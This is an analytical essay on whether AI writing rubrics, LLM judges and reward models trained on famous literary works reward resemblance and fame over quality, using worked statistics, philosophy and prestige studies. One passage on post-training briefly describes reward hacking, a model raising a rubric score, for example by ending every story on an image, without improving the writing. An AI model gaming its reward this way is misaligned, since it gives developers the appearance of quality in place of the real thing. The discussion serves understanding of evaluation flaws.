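# Whether evaluation rubrics learned from celebrated works reward imitation over quality

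## How standards of judgment are learned from admired examples

People usually learn what good writing is from work that others already admire. Teachers assign classics, handbooks quote from them, and AI developers use a similar method to make a computer distinguish good stories from weak ones. In a simple version, an editor collects fifty prize-winning short stories and lists what they share. Perhaps most of them open in the middle of a scene and close on an image, and few explain what the narrator feels. The editor then asks a language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, to score new stories against this list.

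The list accurately describes prize-winning stories. Whether it also describes good stories depends on why those fifty won and on how many forgotten stories, which the editor has not read, have the same features.

Working systems use lists much like this one, wherever the lists came from. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), for example, uses 13 criteria, including "show, don't tell", emotional resonance and originality, to train a model to write fiction.

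### From admired works to a score

The fifty stories are exemplars, works that someone holds up as models of good practice and draws criteria from. Exemplars usually come from a canon, the works that a culture or profession treats as its best through prizes, reviews, teaching and reprinting. The editor's list is a rubric, a written set of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a piece of work.

The editor lacks a contrast set, meaning ordinary or failed works to compare with the exemplars. Without one, the editor can easily be misled by a selection effect, a pattern that comes from how someone chose the sample and not from the thing under study. If the prize juries read mostly stories from four magazines, the house style of those magazines will end up on the list. Contrast sets are also hard to build. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) sorts novels by marks of esteem such as prizes, syllabi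 and bestseller lists, and warns that the novels without these marks still include important genre fiction and other classics.

Turning a rubric into a number takes only multiplication and addition. In the form that Shan and Shao (2026) give in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the score is the sum of each criterion's weight times the text's score on that criterion. Suppose the editor gives "opens mid-scene" a weight of 1, "leaves feelings implicit" 2 and "closes on an image" 3, and marks each criterion 1 if the story meets it and 0 if not:

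- Story A meets the first and last criteria: (1 × 1) + (2 × 0) + (3 × 1) = 4.
- Story B meets the first two: (1 × 1) + (2 × 1) + (3 × 0) = 3.

Some developers also divide by the total weight, here 6, so that scores from different rubrics are comparable. Story A then gets 0.67 and story B 0.50. If the editor swaps the two larger weights, B wins 4 to 3, though neither story has changed. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a small real case of this dependence on the rubric. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored six student essays and 24 model-written ones on a 100-point rubric, and the models' essays scored higher overall. The paper attributes the lead to the rubric's priorities and does not conclude that the models' writing was stronger in every respect.

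Increasingly, an LLM judge decides whether a story meets each criterion. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that developers ask to score or compare texts, with or without a rubric. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) distinguish judges that grade a single text, often from 1 to 10, from judges that pick the better of two. They cite work in which the models' verdicts matched human ones more closely when the models compared two texts than when they graded one. LLM judges have known faults, such as favoring longer answers.

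A reward model does without written criteria. It is a model that developers train to give a text a score that predicts which text people would prefer. The training data are pairs of texts in which one is marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The usual training method is the Bradley–Terry rule, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If the model gives text A the score a and text B the score b, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))). For instance:

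- With scores of 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73.
- With scores of 12 and 11, the gap is still 1 and the chance is still 0.73.

Only the difference between two reward scores matters, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, so a single score has no absolute meaning. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the error in the model's prediction. If the model gives a 0.73 probability that people will prefer text A to text B, and they do choose A, the error is 0.27 and the gap between the scores widens a little. If they choose B, the error is 0.73 and training makes a much larger correction in the opposite direction. Repeating this over many pairs produces a usable predictor of preferences. *RLMR* (2025) used 200,000 human-labeled pairs for its writing reward model, and the best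 Bradley–Terry model in *LitBench* (2025) agreed with human preferences about stories 78% of the time.

Developers use these scorers in post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning, which here means further training an existing model on example answers. During the optimization stage that follows, the model writes several answers, a judge or reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score is now a target, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly treats the rubric score as a proxy objective. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what its designers wanted to measure. For example, a model trained on the editor's rubric might learn to tack an image onto the end of every story.

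### Four ways in

Exemplars can enter an AI system by any of four routes:

- Criteria written from them: a person or a model reads exemplary answers and turns them into a rubric, as when Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write 7 to 20 criteria per question with a reference answer as its guide.
- Preference pairs that contain them: the exemplar fills the "chosen" slot, as in the dataset *gutenberg dpo v0.1*, which pairs a passage from Arthur Conan Doyle's *A Study in Scarlet* with a model's "rejected" attempt.
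- Reference answers shown to a judge: the judge sees an admired answer while it compares two new ones, a method that Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) test in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*.
- Examples inserted into training: the model learns from the exemplar itself, through fine-tuning or, as Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) arranged it in *POLARIS*, through a human-written story placed among the model's own attempts.

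Anyone can read written criteria and object to them, but the criteria can hide how little evidence supports them. The instructions in *OpenRubrics* (2025) have a model compare example responses and restate the differences as criteria, each of which must be "a universal principle", though a few examples are weak evidence for one. Preference pairs come with no stated principle to dispute. The reward model learns whatever separates the chosen texts from the rejected ones, so the assumption about quality is in the labels. In *StoryAlign* (2026), Xia, Peng and colleagues built about 30,000 pairs on the premise that a human story is better than a model's rewrite of it, and checked the premise on 20 samples.

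### What stands in for quality

Researchers cannot measure quality directly, so to test whether any of these scorers tracks it, they compare the scores with proxies for quality. The main proxies for writing are blind expert preference (what experienced readers choose when they do not know who wrote a text), reader preference (ratings, votes and sales) and lasting reputation (whether a work stays in syllabi, anthologies and print).

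Measures of which books are admired can differ sharply. In *Measuring Literary Quality*, Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues (2024) compared 14 proxies for literary quality across more than 9,000 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000, and found that they formed two clusters. One contained the number of libraries that own a book, along with ratings and rating counts from Goodreads, a site where readers review books, and the audiobook seller Audible. The other contained the Norton anthologies, college syllabi, Penguin's classics series and the Nobel Prize. On Goodreads, James Joyce's *Ulysses* averages 3.75 stars from about 125,000 raters, while *The Hunger Games* averages more than 4.3 from over 8 million.

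Lists of classics that Goodreads users compiled themselves landed in the canon cluster, so the data do not quite fit a division between experts and the public. Ordinary readers apparently distinguish the books that count as great from the books they enjoy. The sample's compilers favored novels that many libraries hold, so the clusters describe relative successes and may not hold for books that failed.

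Another problem with reader preference is that one reader's opinion carries very little information about the book. In *Are some books better than others?*, Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025) analyzed 566,121 Goodreads ratings. Differences between books accounted for 3.5% of the variation, and differences between raters, some of whom are more generous than others, accounted for 30%. The remaining two thirds reflects the match between individual readers and books, plus chance. Among practiced reviewers, differences between books accounted for 7.7%.

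Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that an extreme perspectivism about literary quality is justifiable. That seems right for single ratings but is probably too strong for averages. If ratings were independent and texts accounted for 3.5% of the variance, the mean of 100 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.79, where 1 is perfect. The low percentage is more worrying for reward models when a single person labels each pair. That person's general generosity cancels out because they judge both texts, but the idiosyncratic two thirds of the variance does not.

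Blind reading is one way to keep reputation out of the judgment. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, Van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020) asked 48 casual to enthusiastic readers how literary they found eight anonymous 250-word fragments of Dutch novels. They compared the answers with a survey in which about 14,000 readers had rated whole novels identified by author and title. The novels ranked highest and lowest of the eight in the survey kept those positions in the blind test, but the order of the others changed. Van der Heijden's *Tonio*, seventh of 401 novels in the survey, fell behind two thrillers ranked 147th and 156th.

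Van Cranenburgh and Koolen also examined the predictions of computer models trained to estimate the survey ratings from the novels' text alone. For six of the eight novels, these predictions were closer to the survey ratings than the blind readers' ratings were. The models may detect real literary cues that untrained readers miss, or they may have learned the prejudices of the survey's respondents, who marked down suspense novels and women authors. Genre, at least, affects the prose. The pilot results don't show which explanation is right, partly because a 250-word fragment hides the plot as well as the author.

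Prizes are an awkward proxy for readers' opinions of a book because they change those opinions. Amanda Sharkey and Balázs Kovács studied reader reviews of 32 pairs of books, each with one prize winner, and found that readers judged a book more harshly after its award, according to the news summary *Books rate more negatively after winning award, study finds* (2014). A prize also doesn't guarantee a reputation. Public Books' *Who Cares about Literary Prizes?* reports that scholars and Goodreads users took practically no interest in some finalists and even some winners.

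### Three claims to test

The suspicion that rubrics learned from celebrated works reward imitation over quality combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

The fame claim is that the criteria contain features that track fame and not quality. A feature supports the claim if it distinguishes celebrated works from a good contrast set but doesn't predict which texts by unknown writers blind readers prefer. A feature counts against the claim if blind readers still prefer texts that have it, especially when an experimenter has added or removed only that feature. The results may well differ between criteria. Rosenbusch and Korthals cite an experiment in which readers found "show" versions of sentences more engaging than "tell" versions, which supports the old rule "show, don't tell," at least for single sentences. They also cite a study of 60,000 works of fiction in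 which works with one narrative structure were no more popular than works with another. That result would count against a rubric that required a particular story arc.

The resemblance claim is that, given two texts of equal quality, the judge picks the one closer to the exemplars. Testing this requires pairs of texts that blind readers rate equally but that differ in stylistic fidelity, which is how closely a text resembles the manner of a given author or body of work. The claim gains support if the judge picks the closer text clearly more than half the time, and loses support if the judge picks each equally often or agrees with readers when they prefer the text less like the exemplars.

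Holding quality equal is essential here, because resemblance is sometimes a good clue to quality. In one prompt, Shi and colleagues told judges to pick whichever output was more similar to a reference answer. Across 11 models, those judges agreed with human labels 77.7% of the time, against 73.7% for the team's own prompt without a reference. The tasks included following instructions and summarizing, where a good reference settles much of what an answer should contain, as it would not for a short story. In pastiche, a new text written in imitation of a known author's style, resemblance is the whole assignment. In the dataset *Kadenz DPO*, the task is to write a continuation that matches the given prose exactly, and Jane Austen's own next lines are marked as the right choice.

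Two other biases could be mistaken for a preference for resemblance. Attribution bias means judging the same text differently depending on who supposedly wrote it, so a fair test has to hide the names. Typicality bias is a preference for familiar or predictable text, regardless of its quality. A judge with this bias might favor an imitation of Austen because it is easy to predict rather than because it resembles Austen. Researchers can check for typicality bias with perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If the model assigns a one-in-ten chance to each word that actually comes next, the perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

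The sameness claim is that optimizing for the criteria causes homogenization, a fall in the variety of texts across writers, even where each text is good. Evidence for the claim would be that a model's answers to the same prompts grow more similar after training on the criteria, and by more than after comparable training without them. Without that comparison, some other part of post-training could be the cause. Evidence against it would be that scores rise while variety holds steady. Sound criteria don't prevent homogenization, since a model may find one reliable way to satisfy them and use it every time. Adding originality to the rubric may not help much either, because a judge that reads one story at a time can't detect that a thousand others end with the same twist.

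## What can and cannot be inferred from works chosen for their fame

Part of the fame claim follows from arithmetic. If something besides quality helps books become famous, it will be common among the exemplars, and anyone who draws criteria from them is likely to reward it. Publicity, prizes and other readers' opinions may all affect which real books become famous, but an imaginary population of books with one such influence is enough to show how the error arises.

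### Ornate prose in 10,000 books

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 books are good and the other 9,000 are ordinary. Forty percent of the good books have ornate prose, and so do 40% of the ordinary ones, so ornateness is no clue to quality. It does help a book become famous, though, whether the book is good or not:

| Books | Number | Chance of fame | Famous books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and ornate | 400 | 20% | 80 |
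| Good and plain | 600 | 5% | 30 |
| Ordinary and ornate | 3,600 | 2% | 72 |
| Ordinary and plain | 5,400 | 0.5% | 27 |

Of the 209 famous books, 152 (73%) are ornate, compared with 40% of all books. An editor who studies the famous ones will probably make ornate prose a criterion in the rubric.

Fame is still a useful guide to what to read. About 53% of the famous books are good, against 10% of all books, so a randomly chosen famous book is about five times as likely to be good as a book chosen from all books. But knowing that many famous books are good doesn't show which features make them good. Among the famous books, ornate and plain ones are good equally often (80 of 152 and 30 of 57, both 53%).

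If a scorer could detect quality directly, learning from fame would do limited damage. It would at least rank good plain books, 5% of which are famous, above ordinary ornate ones, at 2%. Real scorers have to rely on imperfect signs. Suppose the only available sign is distinctive dialogue, which appears in 60% of good books and 30% of ordinary ones, ornate or plain, and has no effect on fame beyond its link with quality. The scorer can then distinguish four groups:

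| What the scorer can detect | Number | Share famous | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate, distinctive dialogue | 1,320 | 5.3% | 18% |
| Ornate, no distinctive dialogue | 2,680 | 3.1% | 6% |
| Plain, distinctive dialogue | 1,980 | 1.3% | 18% |
| Plain, no distinctive dialogue | 4,020 | 0.8% | 6% |

A scorer trained to predict fame will rank the groups in the order of the table, with ornate books that lack distinctive dialogue above plain books that have it, though the plain books are three times as likely to be good. This happens because ornateness multiplies a book's chance of fame by 4, while distinctive dialogue multiplies it by only 1.7 because it is an unreliable sign of quality. More training data wouldn't help, since the table gives the true rates for the whole population.

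A more reliable sign of quality would help. If distinctive dialogue appeared in 80% of good books and 10% of ordinary ones, plain books with it would be famous slightly more often than ornate books without it (2.6% against 2.4%). So the same exemplars can probably do more harm to a crude checklist than to a judge that reads well.

### Studying only the winners

The editor with fifty prize-winning stories is worse off than this scorer because the editor has no obscure works to compare them with. Only 96 of the 209 famous books (46%) have distinctive dialogue, so an editor who lists the features most of them share would include ornate prose and leave out distinctive dialogue, the only real clue to quality. The list would also include many features that nearly all books have. For instance, if 95% of books are in the past tense, about 95% of famous books probably are too.

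Some features that winners share may be just as common among failures. An article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2004) describes the management scholar Jerker Denrell's account of this problem in companies. Failed firms disappear or change course, so evidence about their strategies is scarce. Managers who copy the people at the top may take the same risks as people who never got promoted.

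The same could easily happen in fiction. Suppose 1,000 novels with an experimental structure include 50 brilliant ones and 500 unreadable ones, while 1,000 conventional novels include 20 brilliant ones and 100 unreadable ones. Experimental novels then make up 71% of the brilliant books, but also 83% of the unreadable ones. Someone who knew only the first figure would take it as a strong recommendation for experimental structure.

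A contrast set fixes much of this. It removes the past tense from the list, because obscure books use it just as often. It adds distinctive dialogue, which appears in 46% of famous books and only 33% of the others. It also shows unreadable experimental novels, if it includes real failures. A set of published but forgotten novels would still leave out the manuscripts that every publisher rejected.

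The contrast set makes the case for ornate prose look stronger, because 73% of the famous books are ornate and only 39% of the obscure ones are. Comparing the two groups shows which features go with fame, but not whether those features improve a book or merely attract attention.

An editor who sees only which books are famous and which are ornate can't tell the first population from a second one that also has 4,000 ornate books and 6,000 plain ones. In the second population, 800 of the ornate books and 300 of the plain ones are good. Exactly 19% of good books become famous, whatever their style, and no ordinary ones do. The result is again 152 famous ornate books and 57 famous plain ones. But here an ornate book is four times as likely to be good as a plain one, so the editor would be right to reward ornateness.

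The editor could compare ornate books only with other ornate books, and plain books only with plain ones. This works in the first population because, within each style, books with distinctive dialogue are famous more often. But the editor must already suspect that ornateness is irrelevant. In the second population, where ornateness is a sound criterion, the same method would remove it.

### When a canon is a good enough signal

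A defender of exemplars can reply that a canon doesn't have to be right about every book. If celebrated works are better on average, a scorer that learns from enough of them should pick up quality and ignore the accidents. This is true under some conditions, which computer scientists have worked out for a similar problem.

In *positive and unlabeled learning*, a system receives some confirmed examples of what it is looking for, plus a pile of unlabeled cases that may or may not qualify. Medical records are one example, because a patient without a diagnosis may still have the disease. An obscure book is in a similar position, since it may be a good book that nobody noticed. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey the assumptions that make learning possible:

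- If the confirmed cases are a random sample of all positive cases, a system can treat every unlabeled case as negative and still rank cases correctly. The second population of books meets this condition.
- The ranking also survives if clearer positives are more likely to get a label. A canon could catch the obvious masterpieces and miss the subtle ones without misleading anyone about which features matter.
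- If labeling depends on other features, there is no such guarantee. Whether a sick person sees a doctor, for example, depends partly on socioeconomic status.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) write in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that most data of this kind have selection biases, often because the labeled cases were easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

These results assume that every confirmed case is a true positive, meaning that no ordinary book ever becomes famous. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) allows errors in both directions and proves that the ranking stays correct under a broad range of them. For example, if 11% of good books and 1.1% of ordinary books in the first population became famous, regardless of style, there would still be 110 good famous books and 99 ordinary famous ones. But a scorer trained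 on them would now rank plain books with distinctive dialogue above ornate books without it, because 2.9% of the former and 1.7% of the latter would be famous.

Almost half the works in that canon are there by mistake, yet the criteria are still sound. So the amount of error matters less than whether the errors favor a particular kind of work. A canon is a safe source for a criterion that rewards some feature if, among equally good works, those with the feature are no more likely to become famous than those without it. This condition is much stronger than a correlation between fame and quality, and a canon can meet it for one feature but not another. Some canons probably fail it for genre, given that the Dutch survey respondents marked down suspense novels.

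### Hume's two safeguards

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume offered a reason to trust at least the oldest exemplars. He held that the rules of composition are general observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages, not products of abstract reasoning. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, he argued, but later generations and foreigners will see the faults because they don't share the prejudice. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later.

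Among the imaginary books, choosing those that stay famous in a later age improves the selection whether or not tastes change, but it improves the criteria learned from them only if tastes change. Suppose the later age judges all 10,000 books afresh and favors plain prose exactly as strongly as the first age favored ornate prose. About 11 books will be famous in both ages. Of these, 92% are good and 40% are ornate, the same share as in the whole population, because the opposite tastes cancel out. If the later age instead shares the first one's taste for ornate prose, about 19 books will be famous in both ages. Again 92% are good, but 91% are ornate.

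The later age must also judge for itself. But Hume himself describes how people with a faint sense of beauty learn to admire what others point out, and how each person won over to a poet wins over others. He was confident that such admiration never settles for long on a rival to the true genius. That is an empirical claim, and one of his own examples now looks doubtful. He thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan equal to Joseph Addison, but *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now much better known than anything Addison wrote.

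Hume's other safeguard is the joint verdict of critics who combine good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice, which he calls the true standard of taste. The last two qualities have statistical counterparts. A rubric needs a contrast set for the same reason a critic needs wide comparison, since a critic who has seen only one level of work can't grade it. Freedom from prejudice means considering only the work itself, which is much of the reason for blind reading.

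Hume says that identifying these critics is a question of fact, to be argued from evidence like any other. But he also writes that the best test of a delicate taste is to appeal to models and principles established by long consent. If critics qualify by admiring Homer, their admiration adds little to the evidence of Homer's quality.

Hume is more careful than many makers of rubrics about drawing rules from works. He argues that the Italian poet Ariosto pleases readers despite his improbable plots and constant interruptions, because his other strengths outweigh them. A list of what Ariosto's poem contains would mix the strengths with the faults. Hume therefore wants rules to rest both on established models and on observing what pleases when it appears "singly and in a high degree". The second source is similar to a modern experiment that changes one feature of a text and leaves the rest alone,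 and it could separate the two populations of books.

Hume would also have objected to the rubric's preference for ornament. "Simplicity is affected by one; ornament by another", he writes, and there is no standard for deciding between such preferences. He thinks a critic who approves of only one style is plainly in error.

### What exemplars do as a training reward

So far the scorer has only ranked existing books. In post-training, its scores change what a model writes, and for one common design we can work out exactly how.

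Take preference pairs in which the "chosen" text is always an exemplar and the "rejected" text is the model's own attempt, as in the dataset with the Conan Doyle passage. Write p_exemplar(y) for the probability of text y among exemplars and p_model(y) for the probability that the original model writes it. Given two texts A and B, one from each source, the odds that A is the exemplar are

p_exemplar(A) × p_model(B) to p_exemplar(B) × p_model(A).

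Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first text wins. With enough data, then, the reward model's score for a text will be

reward(y) = log(p_exemplar(y) / p_model(y)),

plus a constant that makes no difference. A text scores high if it is more typical of the exemplars than of the model. Quality matters only to the extent that it helps to distinguish the two sources.

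Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The standard penalty is a strength b times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average of log(p(y) / p_model(y)) over the texts that the new model p writes. Training therefore tries to maximize the average of

reward(y) − b × log(p(y) / p_model(y)).

To find the best p, define p*(y) as p_model(y) × e^(reward(y)/b), divided by a number Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals b × log Z minus b times the divergence of p from p*. Training can't change the first term. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimum. Inserting the reward gives

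p*(y) ∝ p_model(y) × (p_exemplar(y) / p_model(y))^(1/b),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

At b = 1 the two p_model terms cancel and only p_exemplar remains. A perfectly trained model would then write like the exemplars, with the same merits and faults in the same proportions. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for *distillation*, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model. The teacher corresponds to the exemplars, and the paper's scaling factor λ is 1/b.

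With b below 1, the formula exaggerates whatever sets the exemplars apart. Suppose the original model writes like the whole population of 10,000 books, so that 40% of its output is ornate, and its exemplars are the 209 famous books. The ornate share after training depends on b:

- b = 2: 57%
- b = 1: 73%
- b = 0.5: 91%
- b = 0.25: 99%

Exaggeration affects merits as well. If the reward measured quality perfectly, b = 0.5 would raise the share of good books from 10% to 92%. If the reward depends only on ornateness and distinctive dialogue, the share of good books rises to just 13%, while the ornate share still rises to 91%, so overwritten fiction is a likely result. Even 13% is optimistic, because distinctive dialogue may become a weaker sign of quality once a model produces it for reward.

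Yang and colleagues found that moderate exaggeration can help. With b = 0.8, a student trained to match a mathematics teacher averaged 48.0 on four sets of competition problems, against the teacher's 46.0. Another student, trained to match a coding teacher, averaged 62.1 on three coding tests, against its teacher's 61.2. At b = 0.67, training could become unstable and the results worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that training at this setting risks favoring words whose ratio is misleadingly large. The answers also grew longer. But these teachers had learned from rewards for correct answers, so much of what set them apart was correctness. The difference between famous novels and a model's drafts is a much less reliable guide to quality.

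The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- Developers know both probabilities exactly. In practice they estimate p_exemplar from a limited number of works, and a low b magnifies the errors along with everything else.
- The original model gives at least a small probability to anything the exemplars might contain. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026), which derives the same optimum for single steps of a text, calls this "full support".
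- The reward and the penalty refer to the same original model. Otherwise the terms don't cancel at b = 1.
- Training reaches the optimum. A run that stops early may land somewhere between the original model and the target.

A further difficulty is that a model that fit a small set of exemplars perfectly would only recite them. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) shows that plain fine-tuning on example answers also learns a reward implicitly, and that its exact optimum reproduces each example as often as it occurs in the data. At that optimum, a model trained on 209 different books would recite each one 1/209 of the time. Models write new text because they fit their examples imperfectly, and the formula for the optimum doesn't determine what they generalize from those examples. Learning from examples alone is also a practical question,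 since *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) aims to align language models by reinforcement learning with demonstrations as the only data.

### What blind judgments would change

If readers choose blind between two texts from the same source, the reward reflects how often they prefer one text to another and no longer depends on where a text came from. The optimum is still p_model(y) × e^(reward(y)/b), up to a constant, but no value of b makes the model copy the exemplars. If readers are indifferent to ornateness, the ornate share stays at 40% however weak the penalty becomes. If they like ornateness, the share rises, and their preference is some evidence that it should.

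Even when labels are blind, readers may recognize a celebrated passage, and any liking they have for familiar text will affect the reward. When b is very low, the model still concentrates on a few top-scoring texts, so the claim that its outputs become similar doesn't depend on fame.

Developers may still be able to use exemplars. In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) correct a biased set of positive examples using the probability that each one is truly positive, which could be the average of several annotators' labels. They weight each example by that probability divided by its chance of being in the set. They report that the method works on eight datasets, and the probabilities need not be perfectly calibrated as long as they put the examples in the right order.

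If blind readers judge the famous books perfectly, an ordinary one gets a weight of 0. A good ornate book had a 20% chance of fame, so it gets a weight of 1/0.20 = 5. A good plain book had a 5% chance, so it gets 1/0.05 = 20. The 80 good ornate books then count as 400 and the 30 good plain books as 600, which matches the makeup of all 1,000 good books. Real readers would be less accurate, and no weighting can recover a kind of good book that never becomes famous.

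### Kant on following and imitating

The argument so far assumes that the features of good work stay the same, so that a fair enough sample would reveal them. Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), denied this for fine art. He defined genius as a talent for producing something for which no definite rule can be given, with originality as its main property. Because there can also be "original nonsense", he added that works of genius must be *exemplary*, meaning that other people can use them as a standard for judging.

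According to Kant, a work can set a standard that no one can turn into a formula. Later artists have to gather the rule from the work itself and test their own talent against it. Kant calls such a work a model "not for imitation, but for following", meaning that it awakens another artist's originality, which then produces a new rule. He admits that this is difficult to explain.

For less gifted people, a work of genius gives rise to a *school*, which teaches methodically from rules collected from such works and their peculiarities. A rubric drawn from exemplars works in much the same way. Imitation becomes "aping" when the pupil copies even the deformities, which the genius left in only because removing them would have weakened the idea. A reward based on the ratio of probabilities encourages the same copying, because any feature that is common in exemplars and rare in the model's drafts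 raises the score, whether it is a merit or a deformity.

Kant's account supports the suspicion about imitation, since a judge that rewards closeness to past masterpieces would tend to prefer a competent pupil to the next original writer. But rubrics could still be useful, because Kant also writes that every fine art has a mechanical part that follows rules and can be learned, and that only "shallow minds" think they prove their genius by throwing the rules away. A rubric could check the mechanical part, such as correct language and meter in poetry.

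Kant doesn't offer a better way to score works either. Scoring them by how much they differ from the exemplars would reward original nonsense along with original work, and telling the two apart takes judgment, which he also doesn't reduce to rules. He distinguishes very sharply between what can be learned, which for him includes all of Newton's physics, and what can't, such as writing like Homer. A reader who doubts that distinction can still accept his warning about copied faults.

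### Sibley on lists of conditions

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Frank Sibley (1959) raised a problem that would remain even if fame matched quality perfectly. He distinguished features that anyone with normal senses and intelligence can point out, such as pale colors or a regular meter, from aesthetic qualities that take some sensitivity to notice, such as being graceful, moving or tightly knit. He argued that the aesthetic qualities depend on the ordinary features, but that no list of ordinary features, however long, guarantees that an aesthetic term applies.

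A description of a work's features cannot prove that the work has a particular aesthetic quality, whereas enough evidence can settle whether many other concepts apply. It makes no sense, for example, to deny that someone who learns quickly, weighs evidence well and solves hard problems is intelligent. But a vase described as pale, thin and slightly curved need not be delicate, because the same description could fit an insipid one. Regular meter can make one poem powerful and another monotonous. A failed painting in the manner of Degas may have more in common with a successful one than either has with a successful Fragonard.

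Sibley does allow that a list of features can rule out an aesthetic description. A painting entirely in pale pastels, for example, can't be garish. This suggests that rubrics may be more dependable for catching certain faults than for certifying excellence, at least when their criteria refer to features anyone can check, such as "closes on an image." "Emotional resonance" is an aesthetic term in Sibley's sense, so a rubric that includes it leaves the difficult judgment to the person or model applying the rubric.

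Sibley's argument has limits as an objection to learned scorers. It concerns what a description can guarantee, while a reward model only has to be right more often than not. Sibley also set aside how aesthetic qualities add up to an overall verdict on a work, which is what a reward model is meant to predict. He thought that people learn aesthetic terms from examples, as reward models learn from pairs, although he denied that anyone could extract general conditions from those examples.

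He did consider a man who resembles a learned scorer, one who has no aesthetic sensitivity and hides this by working out generalizations from observation. The man would often be right, but he would be guessing that an object was delicate without seeing that it was, and a slight change in the object could make his guess wrong. Post-training keeps changing the model's stories in whatever direction raises the score, so a scorer can agree with experts about existing stories and still be wrong about the ones that training produces.

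## Studies of how works become celebrated

Real books, unlike the imaginary ones, aren't labeled good or bad. Researchers can still find out which features separate celebrated works from obscure ones, and whether familiarity and luck affect which works people admire.

### Prominent and obscure poets

In *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, Underwood and Sellers (2016) came close to building the editor's scorer from a real canon by training a statistical model to distinguish prominent volumes of English-language poetry from obscure ones. The prominent group contained 360 volumes from 1820 to 1919 that had appeared in 14 selective British and American periodicals, mostly as subjects of reviews. Hostile reviews counted as much as warm ones because Underwood and Sellers wanted to separate books that reviewers noticed from books they ignored.

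Underwood and Sellers drew the contrast set, another 360 volumes, at random from HathiTrust, a digital library that pools the collections of large, mainly American libraries. They left out any author already in the reviewed group.

The model received only the frequencies of the 3,200 most common words, with no information about rhyme, meter or word order. Training gives each word a positive or negative weight. The model adds up a volume's weighted frequencies and converts the sum into a probability that the volume came from the reviewed group, using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry rule. Underwood and Sellers trained 636 versions, each without one author's books, and used each version to classify only that author's books, so the model couldn't classify Tennyson's volumes by memorizing how he wrote.

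The model classified 77.5% of the volumes correctly, or 79.2% after an adjustment for publication date, compared with 50% for guessing. Professors and graduate students who specialized in the period were right 64% of the time. The comparison isn't fair to them, because they saw only single pages while the model had whole books, but it suggests that the difference between the groups wasn't obvious.

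Concrete words and a dark tone raised a volume's estimated chance of review. "Shuddering", "blind", "hollow" and "blank" all had strong positive weights. "Hate" and "bitter" also raised the estimate, but "love" and "sweet" did not. Feminine pronouns raised it too, while "kindness", "valour", "homes", "we" and "our" lowered it. Many of the volumes with the lowest estimates were uplifting religious or political verse, such as George Loomis's *Memorial or Decoration Day*.

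Some of these weights may well reflect quality. Writing handbooks recommend concrete language, and the experiment on "show" and "tell" sentences partly supports that advice. But Underwood and Sellers write that "the model isn't judging quality" and compare it to a literary agent who knows what kind of writing gets reviewed. In their example, the end of Christina Rossetti's poem "Echo", the phrase "breath for breath" raised the model's estimate, while the last line, an abstract reflection on time, made little difference. They consider that line beautiful in its context, but a list of word frequencies can't represent that context.

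They did make one comparison with contemporary opinions of merit, using reviewers' verdicts where these were clear. The verdicts correlated weakly but significantly with the model's estimates, which is some evidence that the same features were associated with approval as well as attention. However, the reviewers knew whose book they were reading, so the test wasn't blind.

The contrast set introduced its own selection effect. Because HathiTrust draws mostly on American libraries, its random American poets were probably more obscure than its random British ones. The model correctly classified 83.5% of the American and Canadian writers but only 74.7% of the British and Irish ones. It was equally accurate for men and women.

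### A century of similar standards

Underwood and Sellers found that models trained on a single quarter-century correctly classified, on average, 76.8% of the volumes from the whole century. They therefore didn't need to train a new model for every twenty years, as they had planned to do because literary histories describe at least one revolution in poetry during the century. One set of word weights could separate Byron from his obscure contemporaries in 1821 and T. S. Eliot from his in 1917. Accuracy was noticeably lower only for the first twenty years, at 66.7%.

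A century of reviewers who all liked dark, concrete poetry would produce this stability whether or not such poetry was better, so the stability does not amount to Hume's test of time. Underwood and Sellers reject the idea that their model ranks poems objectively. They think the standards did change, but too slowly for critics to notice easily.

The approach also works for fiction, though less well. *Finding the great divide* (Underwood, 2017) reports 72.5% accuracy for novels from 1850 to 1949. Underwood adds that the model's boundary in the Victorian period is really "between the prominent and the obscure", because critically prestigious books also tended to sell. When he took the celebrated group only from works reviewed in little magazines, accuracy rose to 83%. This narrower canon was easier to recognize by its style, so a scorer's accuracy may partly reflect how uniform the exemplars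 are.

### Whether familiarity keeps paintings famous

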